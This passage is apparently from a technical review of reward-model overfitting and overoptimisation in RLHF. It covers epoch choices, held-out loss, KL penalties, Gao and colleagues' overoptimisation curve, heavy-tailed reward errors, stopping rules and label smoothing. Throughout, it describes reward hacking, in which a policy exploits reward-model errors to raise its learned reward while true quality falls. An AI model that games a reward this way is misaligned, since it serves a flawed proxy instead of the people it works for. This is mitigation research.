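At the two lower learning rates, two epochs always beat one. At the highest, each extra epoch lowered the score by about three points. Some of the smaller differences may be noise, since two models trained with the same listed settings scored 60.0 and 59.1. The 0.3-point gain for Qwen could be noise, but the 3.5-point gain from a second epoch in the second row is too large to dismiss as noise.

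The best number of epochs therefore depends on the learning rate, so a rule of training for one epoch is incomplete unless it also specifies the learning rate. Multiplying the two gives a crude measure of how far training can move the model. On the Tulu data, three epochs at 0.000001 and one epoch at 0.000003 have the same product, and both scored 60.0. As the product increased, the score rose to 63.5 and then fell to 49.8.

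This does not fully explain InstructGPT's results, where moderate changes to the learning rate made little difference but extra epochs clearly made the reward model worse, possibly because Ouyang and colleagues tracked loss while Malik and colleagues measured accuracy. The two results are compatible because a second epoch can raise the loss by making a reward model overconfident about noisy labels and still improve its rankings.

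The benchmark's "Ties" questions, which have several equally good answers, such as the colours of the rainbow, also bear on the spread of scores within a prompt. A reward model does well on them if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and keeps the right answers' scores closer to each other than to those of the wrong answers. A second epoch improved this result in all four runs at the lower learning rates, for example from 51.7 to 56.1 in the second row of the table. At the highest learning rate, the result fell from 40.3 after one epoch to 31.1 after three. These results suggest that a second epoch at a lower learning rate need not make the spread of scores less sensible, although the questions do not test for collapse directly.

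### From benchmark scores to trained policies

Malik and colleagues then used some of these reward models for best-of-n sampling, in which a language model generates several responses to a prompt (16 in this study) and the reward model picks one. This does not change the language model. They also trained policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm used for InstructGPT. The results below are average scores on standard tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, all for reward models that started from the Tulu model and used the Tulu data.

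| Learning rate | Epochs | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 1 | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| 0.000003 | 1 | 59.1 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| 0.000001 | 2 | 60.0 | 52.2 | 60.1 |
| 0.000001 | 3 | 59.9 | 51.2 | 59.6 |
| 0.00002 | 1 | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| 0.00002 | 3 | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |

In the last two rows, two extra epochs at the highest learning rate lowered the reward model's benchmark score by 5.8 points and the best-of-16 score by 3.5 points, but the score after PPO by only 0.5 points. The first two rows, which have identical settings, differ by 0.8 points after PPO, so a difference of 0.5 means little. The policy scored 54.1 before PPO, so it improved considerably even with the worst reward model in the table.

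Malik and colleagues conclude that training a reward model for several epochs does not inherently hurt the policy. Their PPO results support this, but each score comes from the best checkpoint in the policy's training, across several settings. If a policy improved at first and then declined because of flaws in its reward model, the score would reflect only the improvement. The experiment therefore shows that an overtrained reward model can still produce a good policy if policy training stops at the right time, but it doesn't show what happens when training continues past that point.

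Best-of-16 sampling is more sensitive to reward model errors than PPO, probably because it always takes the response with the highest score. If one response scores too high by accident, it can be chosen over a better one. PPO makes many small updates based on many responses, and a KL penalty limits how far the policy can move towards any of them.

### What recent recipes do

The standard advice is still to train reward models for only one epoch. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this because reward models overfit extremely fast. It adds that a validation accuracy of 68–75% is good and that a higher one often means the model has fitted quirks of the annotation. The training and validation data would have to share these quirks, because memorising individual training labels does not help on new comparisons.

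*Probing Preference Representations* (2025) uses one epoch with a learning rate of 0.00001. *RLBFF* (2025) also trains its Bradley-Terry model for one epoch, citing the risk of overfitting. It does the same for its other models that output a single number, to keep the comparison fair. But it uses three epochs for generative reward models, which answer "Yes" or "No" and take their score from the probability of the answer. The one-epoch rule comes from experience with the Bradley-Terry loss and may not apply to models that train differently.

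Other recipes train longer, for two epochs. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) sets this limit to reduce the risk of brittle reward patterns. *CRISP* (2026) describes training all the parameters of its 0.6 and 4 billion parameter reward models for two epochs. It uses the final checkpoint, so the stopping point depends only on the number of epochs.

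*OR Else* (2026) reports training for three epochs on only 8,000 comparisons, but the underlying language model stays frozen and training changes only a small network on top of it, with about a million parameters. This leaves much less room to memorise labels than retraining a whole language model would, so the repeated passes carry less risk of overfitting.

These recipes show what engineers consider safe, but they are weak evidence of what works best. Malik and colleagues note that developers who release reward models trained for several epochs do not explain which experiments led to that choice.

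### Choosing a stopping signal

Training for a fixed number of epochs does not adjust to how a particular run is going. The usual alternative is to monitor the loss on held-out comparisons. Zhu and colleagues chose their neural reward models this way, evaluating them every 100 steps. They reported results on a separate test set so that the choice of checkpoint would not inflate the results.

Held-out loss detects overconfidence, but it can be too strict. If training doubles every score gap, the loss may rise sharply, even though doubling β as well would leave the policy unchanged. One could correct for this before comparing checkpoints by dividing all of each checkpoint's scores by a single constant, chosen to minimise its held-out loss. Any remaining increase in loss would reflect errors that changing β could not undo. Guo and colleagues used the same correction for overconfident image classifiers.

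The loss can also hide serious errors, because it is an average. Suppose the bandit's reward model scores arm 3 five points above arm 1, a disastrous error for the policy. On new comparisons in the same proportions as the training data, the average loss rises only from 0.582 to 0.585, because just one comparison in a thousand involves arm 3. In their bandit experiments, Zhu and colleagues gave every pair of arms equal weight, which makes such errors visible. This is impossible with real language data, because there are too many possible responses to list.

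Accuracy, the signal that Singhal and colleagues used, is unaffected by harmless rescaling but does not detect overconfidence. It can also fail to reflect differences between reward models that affect the policy. On a dataset of summaries, Zhu and colleagues found that the test accuracy of their standard reward models did not drop significantly with further training. The standard models and those trained with iterative data smoothing differed only slightly in loss and accuracy, but the policies trained on them earned clearly different true rewards.

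Some researchers decide when to stop without using held-out data. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes a reward model for reinforcement learning agents that is trained repeatedly as new data arrive. Each round of training stops once the training loss has changed by less than 10% three times in a row. A fixed number of epochs would not suit every round, because the mix of data changes and demonstrations need fewer epochs than preferences. The rule needs little computation, but it detects only a slowdown in learning, not overfitting. If a model were steadily memorising noise, its training loss would keep falling and the rule would not stop it.

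The most relevant signal for when to stop is the quality of the final policy. Ouyang and colleagues used a similar signal for their supervised models, which learned only from example answers. They trained these models for 16 epochs and chose the final versions by reward model score, which predicted human preferences better than validation loss did.

Loss can also be a poor guide to when to stop in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons, with a loss of the Bradley-Terry form. In the experiments in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), higher evaluation loss went with better win rates, so stopping at the lowest loss selected a worse checkpoint. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open language model, also found that early stopping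 mattered when tuning the policy on preferences. The team trained for one epoch, varied the amount of data, and chose between the results with a suite of tests and by inspecting the model's answers themselves.

Choosing a reward model checkpoint by policy quality takes a lot of compute, because each candidate requires its own reinforcement learning run. Best-of-n sampling is a substitute that needs less compute, because engineers can generate the responses once and use each checkpoint to select among them. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark scores and best-of-16 results, so the benchmark is a reasonable first filter for best-of-n sampling.

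However, neither measure reliably predicts PPO results. One reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.9 on the benchmark and 56.4 in best-of-16 sampling, well above every model in the table of trained policies. But when Malik and colleagues used it to train the Tulu policy with PPO, the policy scored only 54.5, up from 54.1 before training. They attribute this to the reward model and the policy having different origins. Best-of-n sampling is therefore safest for comparing checkpoints from a single reward model training run, where the starting model and the data are the same.

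## Stopping or restraining the training of the policy

Engineers can also keep a flawed reward model and limit how far they optimise the policy against it. They either stop training the policy while the learned reward is still rising, or use a KL penalty to keep the policy close to its starting point. In both cases, they leave the reward model's errors uncorrected and try to get most of the benefit of its correct judgements before the errors make the policy worse.

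### Why more optimisation first helps and then hurts

Suppose a policy starts by giving three responses with equal probability. Their true scores are 1, 0 and 0, but the reward model scores them 1, 0 and 1.1, slightly overrating the third. Zhu and colleagues use the exact solution to the KL-penalised problem to calculate how true reward changes as the penalty weakens. In this example it gives:

| Penalty coefficient | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Learned reward | True reward |
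|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 1.07 | 0.27 |
| 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 1.09 | 0.12 |

At first, the policy mostly shifts probability away from response 2, which the reward model correctly scores low, and the good response becomes more likely. Once response 2 has almost no probability left, further optimisation only shifts probability from the good response to the overrated one, while the learned reward keeps rising.

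### The best stopping point

Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall in language models. They trained policies with PPO and no KL penalty, and found that the gold score followed this curve:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The constants α and β are fitted to the results, so this β is not the penalty coefficient. The starting policy has an average score of 0, and one unit is one standard deviation of the gold scores.

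The slope of the curve is α − β − β log d. Setting it to zero gives the best stopping point:

d* = exp(α/β − 1)

The gold score at the peak is βd*. It falls back to zero at a distance of exp(α/β) from the start, which is always about 2.7 times the distance to the peak.

If α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, for example, the best distance is e², or about 7.4, which is a KL divergence of about 55. At that point the policy has gained 0.74 standard deviations. If training continues to a distance of about 20 (a KL divergence of about 400), the policy loses the whole gain.

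At distance d, the policy achieves a fraction x(1 − log x) of the maximum gain in score, where x = d/d*. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to training time. On this curve, stopping after half the ideal number of steps gives 85% of the maximum gain, but training for twice the ideal number gives only 61%.

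Stopping too soon therefore usually does less harm than stopping too late, which is useful because d* is hard to estimate. If the true β is 0.1 but an engineer estimates 0.12, the target KL divergence drops from 55 to 20 and the policy still gets 91% of the best score. If the estimate is 0.08, the target rises to about 245 and the policy gets only 53%. Outside a synthetic experiment, people would have to judge responses from many checkpoints just to fit the curve.

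Larger reward models had a smaller β and nearly the same α, so policies could train against them for longer before their gold scores declined. By contrast, the gold scores of policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, which suggests the stopping point depends mainly on the reward model. It also depends on the optimisation method. Choosing the best of 60,000 responses produces a KL divergence of only about 10, and reinforcement learning needs a far larger divergence for a similar improvement, so a KL limit that suits one method will not suit the other.

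Gao and colleagues chose this formula empirically, because it fitted and extrapolated best of the several they tried. Its slope is infinite at the starting point, where it probably does not hold.

After stopping, engineers can collect comparisons of the current policy's responses, train a new reward model on them and resume training the policy. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing a total distance d into k such rounds raises the final gold score by βd log k, assuming that α and β stay the same and that the rounds' distances sum to d. With the illustrative values, four rounds would add about 1.0 at a distance of 7.4, more than doubling the gain from a single round. They did not test these assumptions, and they expect the formula to fail when the rounds become very short.

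### A KL penalty compared with stopping

Gao and colleagues also varied the strength of a KL penalty, using a policy and a reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. At any KL divergence, the gold score was the same whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle closer to its starting point, so it affected true quality much as stopping early would.

At the same KL divergence, the penalised policies had a higher learned reward but no measurable improvement in gold score. The penalty therefore widened the gap between learned reward and gold score, so anyone who judged the policies by learned reward would overestimate the penalised ones more. The objective helps to explain the difference in learned reward. A fully trained penalised policy has the highest learned reward possible at its KL divergence, whereas in a run that stops partway, some of the KL divergence may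 come from changes that don't raise the learned reward.

The two methods can produce different policies even when their gold scores are equal. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that one policy's higher learned reward implies that the two differ. The gold model happened to give them the same average score, but they could differ in style or in the mistakes they make.

Early stopping and penalising the policy cannot give equal gold scores with every reward model. If the learned reward were a nearly perfect copy of the gold reward, a policy with more learned reward would also have a higher gold score. The scores can match only when one policy's extra learned reward is almost entirely error.

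Gao and colleagues warn that their result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings. Even in their runs without a penalty, PPO limited how far each update moved the policy from its recent version, which slowed its drift from the starting point. They could not explain why this indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found a clear benefit from the penalty in a later comparison, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained Qwen 2.5 policies of three sizes and stopped every run early based on its win rate in training. The results below are the percentages of test prompts on which GPT-4.1 Nano, which had also supplied the preference labels, preferred the policy's response to a reference response.

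| Training method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| Early stopping only | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| With KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| With KL penalty and resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
| With gradient regularisation | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

The comparison slightly favours the penalties, because the researchers tuned the strength of each one, and a run without a penalty has nothing equivalent to tune. That is unlikely to account for the whole 8.6-point difference between the second and third rows at 3 billion parameters. The result may differ from Gao and colleagues' because of the training algorithm. Ackermann and colleagues made only one update per batch of responses, so their unpenalised runs lacked PPO's limit on how far the policy moves from a recent version of itself.

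Gradient regularisation, the best method in the table, replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on the size of the policy's gradient. This steers training towards policies whose learned reward changes little when their parameters change slightly. The reasoning is that similar responses seldom differ much in true quality, so a sharp peak in the learned reward is probably an error. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method could also favour a broad region where the reward model is wrong.

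The resets in the fourth row periodically replace the penalty's reference policy with the current one. In theory, training with several resets has the same exact solution as training with a single weaker penalty. But when Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, resets achieved a higher gold score than a fixed penalty of any strength they tried. Procedures with the same exact solution can therefore produce policies of different quality, which is another reason not to treat stopping and penalising as interchangeable.

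According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still used a KL penalty in 2026. For tasks with rule-based rewards, such as mathematics problems with known answers, Ackermann and colleagues note that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 removed the penalty, while those of Kimi K2 kept it. A rule that checks the final answer usually leaves a policy fewer errors to exploit than a learned reward model, so these examples are weak evidence for removing the penalty from RLHF. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the penalty as a last resort, because it limits the damage from a faulty reward without correcting the fault.

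### Why a small KL divergence may not be safe

KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, so a small value doesn't guarantee that the reward model is still accurate. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that a policy can have a very high learned reward and a very small KL divergence without being any better than the starting policy. This can happen if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size increases.

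For example, suppose the starting policy gives a particular worthless response once in a million samples, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 100,000. Raising that response's probability to one in a thousand adds about 100 to the average learned reward. The KL divergence from the starting policy is less than 0.01, because the policy behaves as before in the other 999 of every thousand samples.

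Kwa and colleagues show that weakening the penalty can instead raise true quality without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality is itself unbounded and light-tailed. They searched for extreme scores in Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, and found little to exploit. Using the highest-scoring text from their search 1% of the time would give a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The reward models they tested looked mostly light-tailed, but the researchers doubt that real errors are independent of quality. A reward model with bounded scores rules out the heavy-tailed failure.

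Less extreme errors can also make a KL limit unreliable. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compares the KL penalty with a method that estimates which responses resemble the reward model's training data and keeps the policy's outputs among them. With the KL penalty, gold reward rose consistently only while the policy stayed near its starting point, whereas the other method avoided overoptimisation at larger KL divergences. A limit on KL divergence alone therefore rules out some safe changes to the policy and allows some unsafe ones.

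Engineers can combine a KL penalty with a more conservative reward. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) trained several reward models and lowered the reward for responses on which the models disagreed. This reduced overoptimisation under PPO, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty.

### A stopping rule with a guarantee

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) devised a rule that provably stops training before true reward falls. They worked with small environments, such as grids that an agent must cross, where they could calculate the reward of every policy exactly.

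A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. This list of frequencies is a point in space, and a reward function is a direction in that space. The points for all possible policies fill a shape with flat faces. Training moves the policy towards higher proxy reward, the reward it optimises in place of the true one, until the policy reaches a face and then slides along it. After this change of direction, further training can reduce the true reward, even if it was increasing before.

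The rule requires an upper bound, θ, on the angle between the proxy reward and the true reward. An angle of zero means that the two rank all policies identically. If training moves at an angle φ to the proxy reward, the proxy reward rises at cos φ times its maximum rate. The true reward may lie up to θ further away, so in the worst case it changes in proportion to cos(φ + θ). The true reward therefore cannot fall while φ + θ is at most 90 degrees, or equivalently while cos φ is at least sin θ.

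Training should therefore stop when the proxy reward gained per unit of change in the policy drops below sin θ times its maximum. This threshold is 17% of the maximum if θ is 10 degrees and 50% if θ is 30 degrees.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the early-stopping rule on 30,400 combinations of environments and rewards. Without the rule, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of these combinations. The rule prevented every such fall, but on average it reduced the reward by between 10% and 44%, depending on the type and size of environment. The loss tended to be smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

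The rule gives up a lot of improvement because it protects against a fall in any true reward within the angle θ. It stops training as soon as one of them could start to fall, even though nearly all the others would keep rising. In about four-fifths of the experiments, the true reward did not fall even without the rule. The rule therefore makes most sense where a decline in true reward would be much worse than a missed improvement.

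The guarantee also depends on a correct bound, θ. Training stops sooner than necessary if θ is too large, and the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule if it is too small. The researchers knew the angle because they had constructed both rewards, but in RLHF engineers would have to estimate it from expert judgements or from how the reward model learned. They would also need to estimate the policy's frequencies from samples of its behaviour, which is expensive and imprecise. The 19.3% figure comes from randomly generated rewards and does not measure how often language models overoptimise.

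### How the KL budget should grow with the data

More comparisons make a reward model more reliable, so the policy should be able to move further before training stops. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, estimate how much further. They show that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the largest divergence allowed.

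Their theory treats the true scores of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of N such draws is about σ√(2 log N) above the average, and selecting it takes a KL divergence of about log N. A KL budget of K therefore limits the improvement to about σ√(2K). The data impose a second limit, because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses and provide no information about the rest. If only a fraction p of responses are relevant to a given prompt, the policy is in effect choosing among at most 2pM candidates.

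The budget for KL divergence should therefore grow in line with log(pM), by about 0.7 for each doubling of the data and about 6.2 for 500 times as much data. M is the number of distinct comparisons, so repeating the same ones does not increase it. Gao and colleagues found that four passes over a small dataset gave the same gold score as one pass, while a single pass over four times as much data did substantially better.

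Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, adding prompts to enlarge the dataset. They trained each reward model for one pass, then used it to select among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. They recorded the highest average gold score each reward model achieved at any strength of selection.

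For the smallest reward model with noise-free labels, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peak scores, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Across all ten combinations of model size, label noise and selection method, the √log M curve explained at least 94.7%. The evidence for the square root is weaker than for the logarithm, because a curve based on log M fitted the smallest model almost as well with noise-free labels (99.0%) and slightly better with noisy labels.

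These fits describe the height of the peak, not the KL divergence at which it occurs, so the advice on setting the budget rests mainly on the theory. In the theory, exceeding log(pM) brings no further gain but does no harm, because the constructed reward model makes the best possible use of its data. But a real reward model can have errors that further optimisation exploits, as Gao and colleagues' falling curves show.

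The researchers selected or reweighted existing responses rather than training policies with reinforcement learning. Choosing the best of 8,192 responses gives a KL divergence of only about 8. The logarithmic growth may carry over to PPO, but the budgets will not, because PPO uses KL divergence much less efficiently.

### Stopping on downstream scores

Setting a KL budget means predicting when quality will peak. Engineers can instead measure quality during training and stop when it falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) shows why they may need to measure it often. Its experiments trained models of up to 6.9 billion parameters to write summaries, using DPO and two related methods that learn directly from comparisons. The experiments varied the strength of the KL restraint built into these methods, and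 GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with reference summaries.

The win rates followed Gao and colleagues' curve, although a simpler curve, quadratic in d, fitted about as well. With a weak restraint, most models' win rates peaked after about a quarter of the first epoch and then declined. Stopping after one epoch, the rule for reward models, would have been far too late for these policies. Neither the training loss nor accuracy on the comparisons predicted the win rate well, so these measures would not have revealed the decline.

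*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of measurement into an automatic rule for shared computing clusters. The system tests each policy at regular intervals on a downstream evaluation, such as a benchmark not used in training. If the score falls twice in a row, the system ends the run and keeps the best checkpoint. Letting the run finish and then choosing the best checkpoint could produce the same policy, so the main advantage of stopping early is that it frees the processors.

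EvalStop was tested in a simulator that used invented training curves instead of real models. In 60% of the simulated RLHF runs, the evaluation score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through training and then declined. In the rest, it kept improving, apart from noise.

| Stopping rule | Share of stops that were correct | Share of declining runs stopped | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
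| Two consecutive falls in score (EvalStop) | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Fixed point, 65% of the way through | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |

The fixed rule stops every RLHF run, including the healthy ones. Its false-positive rate is below 100% only because the calculation includes other types of training job, which the rule does not stop. For the same reason, EvalStop's rate among healthy RLHF runs could be as high as about 2.3%. The rule based on training loss does poorly because the loss levels off at about the same time in healthy and declining runs.

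Waiting for two falls makes the rule reliable but slow. With an evaluation after every 15% of training, EvalStop reduced the share of computing time spent on runs past their peak from 34.5% to 26.9%. Evaluating after every 5% reduced it to 17.6%, not counting the extra computing time for evaluation. Noisier scores made the rule less accurate. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05 and the simulated declines ranged from 0.10 to 0.30, EvalStop caught 88.9% of declining runs and had a false-positive rate of 7.2%.

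Detection may be easier in the simulator than in practice, because every simulated run either keeps improving or has one clear peak, and the noise is independent between evaluations. The simulator also treats the evaluation score as true quality, whereas a real benchmark can miss a decline in qualities it does not test. Zhang and colleagues say the main validation still missing is a replay of the rule on records of real RLHF runs.

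## Regularising the reward model

Regularisation is meant to reduce errors in the reward model while that model is still training, whereas stopping the policy early or penalising its drift leaves those errors in place. Engineers still train the reward model to predict people's preferences, but they change the labels, the loss or the network so that an extreme fit is penalised or hard to reach.

### Softening every label equally

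The ordinary loss treats each labeller's choice as certain, so a wider gap always lowers it. Label smoothing assumes instead that every label has a small probability ε of being wrong:

loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(gap) − ε log σ(−gap)

If ε is 0.1, the loss on a single comparison is lowest at a predicted probability of 0.9, which corresponds to a gap of log 9, or about 2.2. Widening the gap further raises the loss, so scores stay finite and the held-out loss cannot grow without limit.

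Smoothing does not correct a misleading label. In the three-armed bandit, a chance win for arm 3 would put it 2.2 points above arm 1, and the policy would still choose a worthless response. Smoothing also understates real agreement. If 75% of readers prefer one story, smoothing lowers that share to 70% in the labels, and the fitted reward gap falls from 1.10 to 0.85.

Label smoothing also does not prevent reward collapse. If scores are unbounded, the ordinary loss has no minimum for a prompt whose responses are fully ranked, while the smoothed loss has exactly one, up to an added constant. With ε = 0.1 and four ranked responses, the scores at this minimum are about 1.94, 0.60, −0.60 and −1.94, whether the prompt is a request for a story about a bear or for the name of a president.

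Engineers sometimes add a margin m to the loss, which becomes −log σ(gap − m). This pushes scores further apart unless people are evenly split. If 75% of readers prefer one story, a margin of 1 raises the gap that minimises the loss from 1.10 to about 1.78, and a unanimous label still drives the gap to infinity. A constant margin therefore doesn't reduce overconfidence. A margin based on how strongly the labeller preferred the response is more promising against collapse because, like scaling the loss separately for each pair, it can distinguish close comparisons from clear ones.

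### How iterative data smoothing works

The method that Zhu and colleagues propose, iterative data smoothing, softens some labels far more than others. Each comparison of responses a and b has a label y, the probability that a wins, which starts at 1 or 0. Every round of training first updates the model and then the labels:

parameters ← parameters − α × gradient of the loss on the current labels

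y ← (1 − β)y + βσ(r_a − r_b)

The step size α sets how fast the model learns from the labels, and β sets how fast the labels move towards the model's predictions. Because the loss is an average over all n comparisons, the reward gap between two responses that are compared k times changes with an effective step size of αk/n. But their labels move at the rate β regardless of how often they are compared.

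This example applies α = 4 and β = 0.1 to the bandit's 1,001 comparisons and treats each pair's gap separately to keep the arithmetic simple. Arm 1 wins 73.1% of its 1,000 comparisons with arm 2, and the effective step size for that pair is about 4. Arm 3 wins its only comparison with arm 1, where the effective step size is about 0.004.

All predicted probabilities start at 0.5. In the first round, the frequent pair's gap rises by 4 × (0.731 − 0.5) = 0.924, and the rare pair's by 0.004 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.002. The frequent pair's new gap implies a probability of 0.716, so its average label barely moves, to 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.716 = 0.729. The stray label falls from 1 to 0.95. Further rounds give:

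| Round | Frequent pair: gap | Frequent pair: average label | Rare pair: gap | Rare pair: label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.731 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.924 | 0.729 | 0.002 | 0.950 |
| 2 | 0.979 | 0.729 | 0.004 | 0.905 |
| 3 | 0.988 | 0.729 | 0.005 | 0.865 |
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.729 | 0.013 | 0.676 |

The frequent pair's gap is close to its true value of 1 after two rounds. The stray label weakens before the model has learned much from it, and the rare pair's gap levels off at about 0.02. With hard labels and the same step size, that gap would reach about 1.3 after 1,000 rounds and keep growing.

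If arms 1 and 3 were the only ones, arm 3's lead of 0.02 would still mislead the policy. In the full bandit, arm 1's wins over arm 2 raise arm 1's score by about half a point while arm 3's score hardly changes, so arm 1 has the highest score. As with stopping after one step, a rarely compared response stays near its starting score, however good or bad it is.

Zhu and colleagues set β to 0.7 in their experiments with neural networks. If the model gives the labelled winner a probability of 0.75 after one epoch, the label becomes 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.825. If the model gives it 0.3, the label drops to 0.51, which is close to even. If the prediction stays at 0.3 for another epoch, the label drops to 0.36 and now favours the other response. The method therefore depends on the first epoch's predictions being mostly right, and it can reverse a correct but unusual label as easily as a mistaken one.

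### Whether smoothing removes the need to stop

Theorem 3.3 analyses a pair of responses with continuous equations in place of separate rounds. Their only resting point has a gap of zero and a label of one half. Scores are accurate only for a limited period before that. For a pair compared k times, in which one response wins a share μ, the training time T must make αkT large while keeping βT below some small number δ. The predicted probability then differs from μ by at most

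max(2(1 − e^(−δ)), e^(−μ(1−μ)αkT))

If δ is 0.05 and the second term is negligible, the error is at most 0.10. According to this analysis, the gaps reach their correct values and then disappear, so engineers still have to choose when to stop training.

This conclusion depends on a simplification in the equations. They use a single label variable for all comparisons of a pair, and as it moves to one half, it erases the difference between wins and losses. In the published algorithm, each comparison has its own label. With small steps, the gap d then settles where

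k(μ − σ(d)) = (βn/α)d

Adding a penalty proportional to d² to ordinary Bradley-Terry training gives the same solution. A thousand comparisons easily outweigh this penalty but a single one does not, so the bandit could train indefinitely. That result does not carry over to a neural network, whose parameters affect many predictions at once, and Zhu and colleagues still chose their neural checkpoints by validation loss.

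They also describe a second version, which keeps the original labels and multiplies each comparison's loss by max(2c − 1, 0), where c is a running estimate of the model's confidence in the label. A comparison with a confidence of 0.75 gets half weight, and one at or below 0.5 is ignored. The true gaps are a stationary point of this version, but in preliminary experiments it overfitted and did worse than the first. Zhu and colleagues suggest that long-run guarantees may be a poor guide when a model has many parameters and comparatively little data.

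Neither version addresses collapse directly. If the scores for different prompts are independent and start out equal, two prompts with complete rankings of the same length receive identical updates and end with identical scores. A network that generalises between prompts might preserve some differences, but Zhu and colleagues did not measure this.

### Pessimistic estimation

Iterative data smoothing grew out of pessimism, an older idea from research on bandits. A pessimistic method fits the scores as usual and then subtracts a term for uncertainty:

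pessimistic score = fitted score − λ/√n

The value of λ is larger for responses with fewer comparisons. If one response scores 1.2 with an uncertainty of 0.9 and another scores 1.0 with an uncertainty of 0.1, subtracting the uncertainty gives adjusted scores of 0.3 and 0.9, and the policy chooses the second. With enough data, the policy's shortfall from the best response shrinks to zero, provided that scores are bounded and the best response appears in comparisons often enough.

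This correction addresses overoptimisation but comes too late to prevent reward overfitting. If full training has already given arm 3 an infinite score, subtracting a finite amount leaves it infinite. Smoothing acts during training, before the score can grow. It also doesn't require a confidence interval for a neural network, which is difficult to calculate and takes a lot of computation.

### A test against an early-stopped reward model

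Zhu and colleagues first compared the three methods on 10-arm and 20-arm versions of their difficult bandit, with only 60 comparisons. The standard and pessimistic models both overfitted, while the smoothed model's test loss fell until it converged. As the KL limit loosened, policies based on the smoothed scores reached the best possible reward, while the other two sets of policies overoptimised. The researchers attribute pessimism's failure to the unbounded scores. They ran only one random seed and note that the policy results depend heavily on which comparisons are drawn, so the bandit results illustrate the mechanism but are weaker evidence of its reliability.

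The experiment with language models is more informative. It used prompts and responses from the Helpful and Harmless dataset, a collection of human-labelled conversations, and relabelled them with a 6-billion-parameter gold model trained on the same dataset. It trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on the new labels, then used PPO to train a 125-million-parameter policy against each one. The KL coefficient was 0.001, a twentieth of InstructGPT's.

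The smoothed models' loss kept falling steadily after the standard models had begun to overfit. Zhu and colleagues trained policies against the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss for both kinds of model, so the standard models had the benefit of early stopping. Policies trained against the standard models still overoptimised, while those trained against the smoothed models kept gaining gold reward.

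This is direct evidence that softening the labels can work better than stopping ordinary training at its best point. However, Zhu and colleagues found it helpful to return to the best checkpoint at the end of each epoch, because a bad set of updated labels could damage the model. Their smoothing method therefore used the validation data repeatedly to choose checkpoints. Without a run that restores checkpoints but keeps the original labels, we cannot tell how much of the gain came from the soft labels alone.

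### Keeping the hidden states useful for writing

Another approach is to protect what the network knew before it became a reward model. A reward model's new output layer starts from random values, and training it can distort the hidden states beneath it. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, keep the original word-predicting layer as well and train both layers on the same hidden states:

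total loss = (1 − α) × preference loss + α × text loss

In the version that worked most consistently, the text loss falls as the network becomes more likely to generate the preferred response. The hidden states must therefore keep representing language well, which makes it harder for training to change them to fit quirks of the comparisons.

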